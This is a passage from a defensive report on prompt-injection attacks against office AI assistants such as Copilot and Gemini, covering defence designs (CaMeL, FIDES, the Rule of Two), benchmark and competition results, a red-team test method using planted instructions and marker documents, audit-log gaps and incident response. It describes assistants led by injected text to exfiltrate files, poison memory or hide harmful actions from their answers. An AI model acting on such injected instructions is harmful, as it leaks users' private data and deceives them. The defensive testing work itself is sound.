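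A clear instruction also helps. In another 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked the assistant to do a task the user had authorised and to send an outsider a message the user had not authorised. GPT-5.4 sent the message in 34% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said that outside messages needed their approval, neither model sent any. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 65% to 12%, which is still too high for the instruction to be a reliable safeguard.

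### The Rule of Two

Other designs assume that some injections will succeed and limit what happens next. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that in one session an assistant should have no more than two of these three abilities:

- **A:** process untrusted input
- **B:** access private data or sensitive systems
- **C:** change something or communicate with the outside

A person or another reliable check should supervise an assistant that needs all three. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third part also covers changes inside the company, such as deleting a meeting.

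Meta describes three ways for an email assistant to comply. It can read only mail from trusted senders, work without private data, or send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The last option suits most offices. But it's easy to misjudge which abilities an assistant has. Copilot's ordinary chat seemed able only to read untrusted text and private data, until EchoLeak showed that displaying an image could also send data out.

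An assistant can change which abilities it has during a session. For example, it can research a subject on the web, then permanently turn off outside communication before opening internal files. Injected text from the web may still be in its context, so it could give a false answer, but it can't send the files out. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent misinformation and that users may approve a harmful action without reading it.

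### CaMeL plans before it reads

The Rule of Two restricts a whole session, while CaMeL, a design from 2025, tracks individual pieces of data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains how that design works. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to summarize the merger emails and send the summary to Anna.

A planning model receives only this request and writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, to find the emails, summarise them and send the result to Anna. Separate software, the interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls. A second model reads the emails and writes the summary, but it can't give instructions to the planning model. If the stranger's email says to forward the agreed price elsewhere, the program contains no such step and the second model can't add one.

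The stranger could still make the second model put a false price in the summary. An attacker can also try to change the details of a planned action, such as an address the program takes from an email. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these tags and allows or denies the call.

### FIDES labels data by trust and secrecy

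*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that can revise its plan as it works. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. When FIDES combines data, the result is trusted only if every part is, and only people who may read every part may read the result. For example, if the bank, the employee and Anna may read one document, and the auditor, the employee and Anna may read another, only the employee and Anna may read a summary of both.

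The software can then apply two rules before a tool call:

1. An action with consequences may go ahead only if it depends on trusted data.
2. If S is the set of people who may read the data and R the set of recipients, the software may send it only if R ⊆ S, meaning that every recipient may read it.

A strict version of the first rule would block almost everything after the assistant read one outside email. FIDES avoids this by replacing untrusted text with a variable, a name such as "email 1 body", before the text reaches the planning model. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading the text.

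Sometimes the assistant's plan depends on what untrusted text says, as when a user asks it to book any meeting that an email requests. FIDES can have an isolated model read the email and answer only yes or no. That answer is one bit, too little to carry instructions. A stranger's email could still trigger a "yes" and get an unwanted meeting booked, but the answer couldn't be used to start a search for salaries.

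The rules control data that a tool call sends directly. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can observe which tools the assistant uses may still infer a little about the data.

### "Send the report to the address in Bob's email"

In this request, the employee chooses the action and the report but leaves the address to an email. A system like FIDES would handle it in five steps:

1. The planning model reads the request, which is trusted, and decides to find Bob's email, get the address and send the report.
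2. The search finds the email. The software labels the body untrusted and shows the planning model only a variable.
3. An isolated model reads the body and extracts an address. The address is still untrusted.
4. The software retrieves the report, along with the list of people who may read it.
5. The planning model asks to send the report, and the software checks both labels before it runs the tool call.

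The most lenient policy that Costa and colleagues discuss allows a call if trusted text led to it. The employee asked to send the report, so the software would send it even if an attacker had written the address. Their stricter policy for messages allows untrusted text in the message itself but also requires a trusted recipient, so it would block this request.

A company could combine the stricter policy with a confirmation prompt. These settings are one possible version:

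| Where the address comes from | Who may read the report | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The employee typed it | The address's owner, among others | Allow |
| Bob's email, and it matches his entry in the company directory | Bob, among others | Allow, using the address from the directory |
| Bob's email, and it isn't in the directory | Anyone, because the report is public | Refer to the user |
| Bob's email, and it isn't in the directory | Named employees only | Block |

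When the software asks the employee to approve the request, it can show the address and the email that address came from, because the label records the source. If the employee approves, the software should trust the address only for this message.

The employee may have meant the address Bob wrote from. Costa and colleagues point out that mail servers can authenticate senders using DMARC, a standard for checking whether a message really comes from the domain in its sender address. The software could then trust the address without trusting the body. But DMARC can't detect a takeover of Bob's account, or a stranger who registers a new domain and calls himself Bob.

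### FIDES on AgentDojo

AgentDojo contains 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, according to *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025). Its four groups cover office work, Slack, banking and travel, and the office group includes email, calendars and cloud files. Costa and colleagues used it to compare FIDES with a basic assistant, both running on GPT-4o. The averages below give the four groups equal weight, and the completion rates are for runs without attacks:

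| System | Office tasks completed | Average across the four groups | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic assistant | 75.0% | 84.3% | 152 |
| Basic assistant with policy checks | 37.0% | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5% | 60.6% | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 50.0% | 0 |

The attack counts leave out cases that the researchers thought AgentDojo had scored incorrectly. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with policy checks, all in Slack.

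The researchers emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic assistant with the same kind of checks. With OpenAI's o1 model, the lead was 16 points. But a company that has no such checks now would be switching from an unprotected assistant. On GPT-4o, switching from that to FIDES with checks cut the share of office tasks completed from 75% to 59%.

The result of zero successful attacks also depends on which fields were labeled untrusted. The researchers marked a type of field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so their labels covered every entry point in the test. In a real office, someone has to decide which fields outsiders can write to, and may miss one.

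The office tasks were also fairly easy for this design because only 5% required the assistant to choose its actions based on what it read, compared with more than 40% in banking and Slack. An employee who often asks an assistant to "deal with whatever Bob needs" would probably be blocked more often than the office score suggests.

### What later tests found

Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL and nine other defences on five models in June 2026. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it caused the largest drop in tasks completed on four of the models. Their AgentDojo tests covered banking, Slack and travel, not office work. In the office tests by Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, CaMeL stopped most attacks but left most of the users' tasks unfinished. These results come from different models and attacks, but both suggest that CaMeL's protection substantially reduces the number of tasks an assistant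 completes.

AgentDojo has become less informative. *APPA* (2026) leaves it out because the latest models resist its attacks without any added defence. So even if no attacks succeed against a new system there, its defences may not have stopped any of them. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also finds that some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information the user's task needs, such as the details of a bill, so the task can't be completed whatever defence is used. This makes defences look less useful under attack than they are.

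*APPA* proposes a system for controlling where information flows and tests it on a newer benchmark, AgentThreatBench. None of 720 attacks succeeded across three models, and the assistant completed 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks. Comparison versions with open policies completed 90.0% to 92.5%, but 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks on them succeeded. As with FIDES in 2025, the assistant completed fewer tasks with the protection in place.

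Assistants that are each protected against prompt injection can become vulnerable when they are connected. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes attacks on a group of agents that each used CaMeL separately. A coordinating agent copied text from a website into its instructions to a Slack agent, whose planning model then treated the text as trusted. When the system was redesigned so that agents passed such text through a separate data channel, the researchers saw no successful attacks. A company that links agents from different vendors should check that untrusted text is still labelled as untrusted after one agent passes it to another.

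### What Google and Microsoft disclose

According to Gavish, Google uses a central "Policy Engine" to control which tools Gemini may call, how it handles web addresses, and which calls may follow one another. Google calls the rules on call order "tool chaining policies". It doesn't publish these rules or say how often attacks get past them.

*Securing Workspace GenAI at Google* gives one concrete example, blocking requests to outside addresses after the assistant has accessed Workspace data. If Gemini had read the merger emails, this rule would stop it from fetching the stranger's web address. It would also stop Gemini from looking up today's news in the same session if the employee asked it to compare the price. The rule wouldn't prevent an attack like Miggo's, where Gemini wrote private information into a calendar event. The summary doesn't specify which Gemini features use the rule, so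 an assessor can't assume that it protects a particular one.

Google is more specific about images. Google says that Gemini doesn't display images from external addresses, which closes the route that EchoLeak used.

Microsoft says it uses hardened standing instructions, spotlighting and Prompt Shields, and blocks known exfiltration methods deterministically. In its July 2025 account, Microsoft lists FIDES under research. It doesn't say that Copilot uses FIDES, or describe any rules on sequences of tool calls. Microsoft says it designs its systems so that successful injections won't affect customers' security. That is the right goal, and Microsoft similarly advises developers to assume that injection is inevitable and contain it. But the ReLeak researchers got data out of Copilot in 2026 by three routes.

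Neither company discloses enough for a customer to judge whether its assistant tracks untrusted text through to a tool call. An assessor can ask whether the software labels outside text, whether the label survives in summaries, memory and generated files, and which tool calls the software then blocks. The assessor can also test the assistant by asking it to fetch a harmless page from a test server. In a new session, the assessor has it read an email before asking for the same page. If the second request repeatedly fails while the first succeeds, the software probably has a rule that blocks such requests after the assistant reads email. If both succeed, the assistant can still contact an outside server after reading private mail.

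## Testing the protections and watching them in use

Because the vendors disclose so little, an organisation has to test how its own assistant behaves. The tests can use harmless instructions and made-up data and still show how far a real attack would get.

### A test an organisation can run

The tester needs a separate account with the same licence, group memberships and policies as someone whose access matters, such as a finance analyst. An account in no groups would make the assistant look safer than it is. The mailbox should hold a few hundred ordinary messages, because in an otherwise empty one the search will nearly always select the planted email.

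An account like this can open real files too, so the planted instructions should tell the assistant to fetch only marker documents and send them only to a mailbox or web server that the company controls. A marker document is a harmless file with an invented fact that appears nowhere else, such as the budget of a project that doesn't exist. The tester puts one in the account's mailbox, one on a team site, one on a site hidden from Copilot and one in a folder of confidential files, each with a different figure. If a figure turns up in the receiving mailbox or on the server, the tester knows which document leaked.

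The tester then plants one instruction at each entry point in the inventory, using an outside account wherever an outsider could write there. Each instruction tells the assistant to put a code word in its answer, find a marker document and send the figure to the test address. The tester plants the instructions one at a time, and clears the assistant's memory and starts a new conversation before each run, so that it is clear which instruction caused a result.

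Each test instruction needs several wordings, because a tester who tried only direct commands would have missed ReLeak. One version should be designed only to make the assistant report a wrong figure.

For every run, the tester records three outcomes separately:

| Instruction followed? | Marker retrieved? | Figure sent or action taken? | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The model ignored the instruction, a filter removed it, or the search never selected it |
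| Yes | No | No | The instruction redirected the model, but permissions or site settings kept the marker out of reach |
| Yes | Yes | No | Only a closed route or an unanswered confirmation prompt stopped the leak |
| Yes | No | Yes | The assistant sent or changed something without needing private data |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The attack worked from start to finish |

A tester who recorded only leaks would count the third row as a pass, although one new exfiltration route would turn it into a theft. To fill in the table, the tester has to check the audit record, the server log, the sent folder, the calendar and the list of saved memories as well as the chat window, because an injected assistant can give a normal-looking answer.

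Testers need to repeat the whole test in each application, because a clean result in Outlook is weak evidence that Word is safe. Embrace The Red found that Copilot in Outlook lacked a memory feature that Copilot's main chat had at the time, and that the list of servers a browser could contact varied with the site hosting Copilot. Nine entry points in five applications make 45 combinations, so most organisations will have to run a few trials of each and save the long series for the most dangerous.

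### What a clean result proves

Suppose the assistant resists the planted instruction in all n runs. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an assistant resists a prompt injection in all 300 test runs, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. After ten clean runs, it could be as high as 26%, so a short series can reveal only obvious failures. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. Even a 1% rate is too high against an attacker who can try hundreds of times.

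Only runs in which the planted text reached the model count towards n. If the search selected the email in 60 of the 300 runs, n is 60 and the upper limit on how often the model follows the instruction is 4.9%. The tester can often identify these runs from the audit record, which lists the items Copilot used.

The limit also applies only to the attacks the tester tried. A tester who runs one wording three hundred times learns a lot about it, but almost nothing about other wordings. An attacker keeps changing the wording until something works, rather than picking one at random.

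### Microsoft's LLMail-Inject competition

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition, held by Microsoft and its partners, in which hundreds of people attacked a simulated email assistant. Participants wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a message that its user hadn't asked for. On two of the four levels, a search had to select the email first. On the hardest level, the message also had to contain a profit forecast from another email. Participants knew which defences they faced and learned which stages each attempt had passed, but they couldn't see the assistant's answers.

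The organisers used spotlighting, Microsoft's Prompt Shields classifier, a language model acting as a judge, and TaskTracker, which checks a model's internal activity for signs that outside text has diverted it from the user's task. A fifth setting combined all four. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts in two phases.

In the first phase, about 3,000 of 370,724 attempts (0.8%) succeeded from start to finish. Of the emails that the defences flagged, 19% would have triggered the assistant's sending tool, compared with 4% of those that got through. Wording subtle enough to avoid detection was apparently less likely to make the model follow the attacker's instructions.

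The defences look much weaker when measured by the share of teams that eventually succeeded. On the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried beat the classifier, 53% beat spotlighting, 44% beat TaskTracker and 32% beat the judge. Even when all the defences were used together, 17% of teams beat them. Across all levels, successful teams needed an average of 89 attempts before beating the classifier and 506 before beating the judge.

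The organisers strengthened the defences for the second phase and blocked close copies of earlier attacks, and nobody beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences switched on. This is encouraging, but the second phase used only the two levels without a search, and the organisers changed so much at once that they can't tell which change helped.

The researchers later replayed attacks from the competition on other models. The attacks triggered an unauthorised tool call 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5 with high reasoning. SecAlign failed 32% of the time, compared with less than 5% on older benchmarks such as AgentDojo. When the researchers had a model rewrite the attacks to delete calendar events, 45% worked on GPT-4o. The attacks are public, so an organisation can adapt them for its own tests.

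### Attacks adapted to the defence

A developer can tune a defence to any fixed set of attacks, so the resulting score is hard to trust. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, choosing a method to suit each one. Most of these defences had reported near-zero success rates for attackers. In the automated attacks, software proposed a wording, scored how close it came to working, and used the score to write better ones. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences by hand in an online competition.

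Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The standard AgentDojo attacks had succeeded against spotlighting as little as 1% of the time, but the adapted ones succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard did better than the other three classifiers but still failed in 71% of cases, compared with the 28% that Ma and colleagues measured using different attack software. MELON failed in 76% of cases, and in 95% once the attack software had a description of how MELON worked.

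On a subset of the scenarios, the automated attack search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

There are two reasons not to apply these figures directly to Copilot or Gemini. First, the researchers gave their attack software generous computing power and, when it attacked a classifier, access to the classifier's confidence score, which an outsider can't see in a commercial product. An outsider can, however, buy a licence and practise on their own mailbox. Second, all 12 defences depend on a model or classifier recognising or resisting an attack, and the study didn't test designs such as CaMeL and FIDES, which block tool calls by fixed rules.

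A success rate below 1% and one above 90% can both be correct because they measure different things. LLMail-Inject's 0.8% is a share of all attempts, including every early failure. Nasr and colleagues measured how often an attacker who keeps adjusting the attack eventually succeeds. The share of attempts is a fair guide to the risk from a mass mailing that uses a single untested wording. The results for persistent attackers are more relevant to a company that expects someone to target its finance director.

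Later competitions show large differences between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026) reports on one in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final answer. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

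According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan has repeated its injection contest several times, most recently in August 2026, and has set up a three-week bug bounty on finished agent products. Results from finished products would be more useful to an office, because many of an assistant's protections are in the software around the model.

An organisation can't stage a contest like these, but it can give one capable colleague a description of the defences and a few days to beat them. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers about every defence in the system. They also warn that models used to score attacks make mistakes and can be fooled, which is another reason to judge the results by the server log.

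### Comparing results with a defence on and off

A low attack success rate doesn't show which defence is responsible. Gavish explains that Google simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other Workspace apps with a standard set of test material, once with a given defence on and once with it off, so any difference between the two runs is due to that defence. Google doesn't publish the rates. Its test attacks are variants of ones it already knows, so the comparison can't show how well a defence would work against an attacker who had studied it.

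Customers can do the same with the settings they control, such as the rule that excludes external email or the switch for web search. If 30 of 300 attacks succeed with the rule off and three with it on, the rule has cut successes by 90%. If none succeed either way, the tester has learned nothing about the rule and needs stronger attacks. The tester should also give the assistant the same ordinary tasks under both settings, because a defence that blocks everything would stop legitimate work as well as attacks.

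### What the logs have to show

Tests cover attacks that somebody thought of. For the rest, the organisation depends on records of what the assistant did. An investigator needs five things from them, and Microsoft's documentation of Copilot's audit records from February 2026 covers only some:

| What to record | What an investigator learns from it | What Copilot's audit records contain |
|---|---|---|
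| Content retrieved | What the attacker may have obtained, and where the instructions came from | Each file, email or other item used, with any sensitivity label |
| Tool calls | What the assistant did | Whether it read, created or changed an item, and which plugins were on |
| Destinations | Who received the data | No field for recipients or outside web addresses among the common properties |
| Approvals | Whether the user agreed to an action | No field among the common properties |
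| Memory changes | Whether the attack could continue in later conversations | No entries |

Each retrieved item also has a marker showing whether Microsoft's software detected an injection in it. An alert on that marker is worth setting up, but it will catch only attacks the detector recognised. A second alert could flag conversations in which Copilot used both an outsider's email and a confidential file. Many of these will be innocent, so it makes sense to start with the few employees with the most sensitive access.

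The audit records don't contain the text of prompts and answers. Investigators have to get the text from a hidden folder in the user's mailbox with eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for legal and internal searches, according to *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog. For AI applications from other vendors, Microsoft logs users' activity only if the customer turns on pay-as-you-go billing, and keeps those logs for 180 days.

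Audit records can also be wrong. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a gap, since closed, that let Copilot use a SharePoint file without naming it in the audit record. A tester can check for similar gaps by asking Copilot about a test document and looking for it in the log.

The gap for memory has lasted longer. In April 2026, Microsoft said in its documentation that memory actions produced no audit entries, and it still said so in mid-May. In August, it listed a feature in development that would preserve earlier versions of memory items for investigations, with release planned for September, but the description doesn't mention audit entries. An administrator can check whether memory actions are now logged by saving a harmless memory in the test account and searching the audit log for it a day later.

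This has become more urgent because Microsoft (2025) scheduled the general release of memory based on users' chat history for mid-September 2026. With this feature, Copilot can retain details that users never asked it to save.

### Responding to an attack

If responders suspect from the logs or an employee's report that an attacker has hijacked an assistant, the order of their steps matters, because some steps destroy evidence they need for others.

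1. **Suspend the assistant's access.** Do this for the affected employee and for anyone else who received the same item, and pause scheduled tasks. Switching off memory is a poor substitute. Copilot stops using saved memories but keeps them, and it deletes what it has inferred from chat history after 30 days.
2. **Preserve the logs.** Export the audit records and the text of the conversations. A legal hold on the mailbox doesn't protect Copilot's memories, as davidrobbins points out, so export those separately. Pages created with Copilot need their own hold.
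3. **Find and remove the planted item everywhere.** Keep one copy as evidence, then search every mailbox, calendar, shared folder and channel. Include replies and files that the assistant wrote after reading the item, since they may repeat its instructions in other words.
4. **Clear the memory.** Administrators can find saved and inferred memories with eDiscovery and delete them through Microsoft Graph. They can't search the user's custom instructions, so the employee has to check those. Deleting a conversation leaves its saved memories in place. So does changing the password: TechRadar reports that the memories planted in the CoSnitch attack survived new passwords, ended sessions and re-enrolled devices.
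5. **Revoke connector grants.** Withdraw every permission that the assistant holds in other services. The employee can reconnect the necessary ones later, with narrower access.
6. **Establish what the assistant read.** List the items in the audit records from the first time the assistant could have read the planted text, and compare them with any evidence of what left the company. If the records have gaps, assume that the attacker obtained everything of value within the assistant's reach.
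7. **Replace exposed credentials.** Change every password, key and recovery code in the items on that list.

Changing credentials comes last because a still-compromised assistant could leak the new ones, as the Copirate 365 demonstration showed. But if a password has certainly leaked, the employee should change it as soon as the assistant has lost its access, without waiting for the full list.

Afterwards, the tester should add the attack to the regular tests and run it again in each application, including those the attacker didn't use.

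### Evidence of real attacks

Most of what the public knows about attacks on office assistants comes from researchers' demonstrations. EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ReLeak, Copirate 365 and the calendar attacks on Gemini all worked on real products, but as demonstrations they don't show how often criminals try such attacks.

The evidence of attempts to manipulate assistants' memories is firmer. The promotional prompts that Microsoft found in email traffic targeted real users, although the companies behind them wanted favourable recommendations, not stolen files.

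Confirmed losses are harder to find. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak have no known victims. The $47,000 cryptocurrency transfer in 2024 was a real loss, but it involved neither an indirect injection nor an office suite.

The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that there are none. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak, but an outside research team can't search the logs of Microsoft's customers. Victims may not know they were affected either, since EchoLeak's email stayed out of the listed sources and ReLeak's generated files leaked data without using the customer's network.
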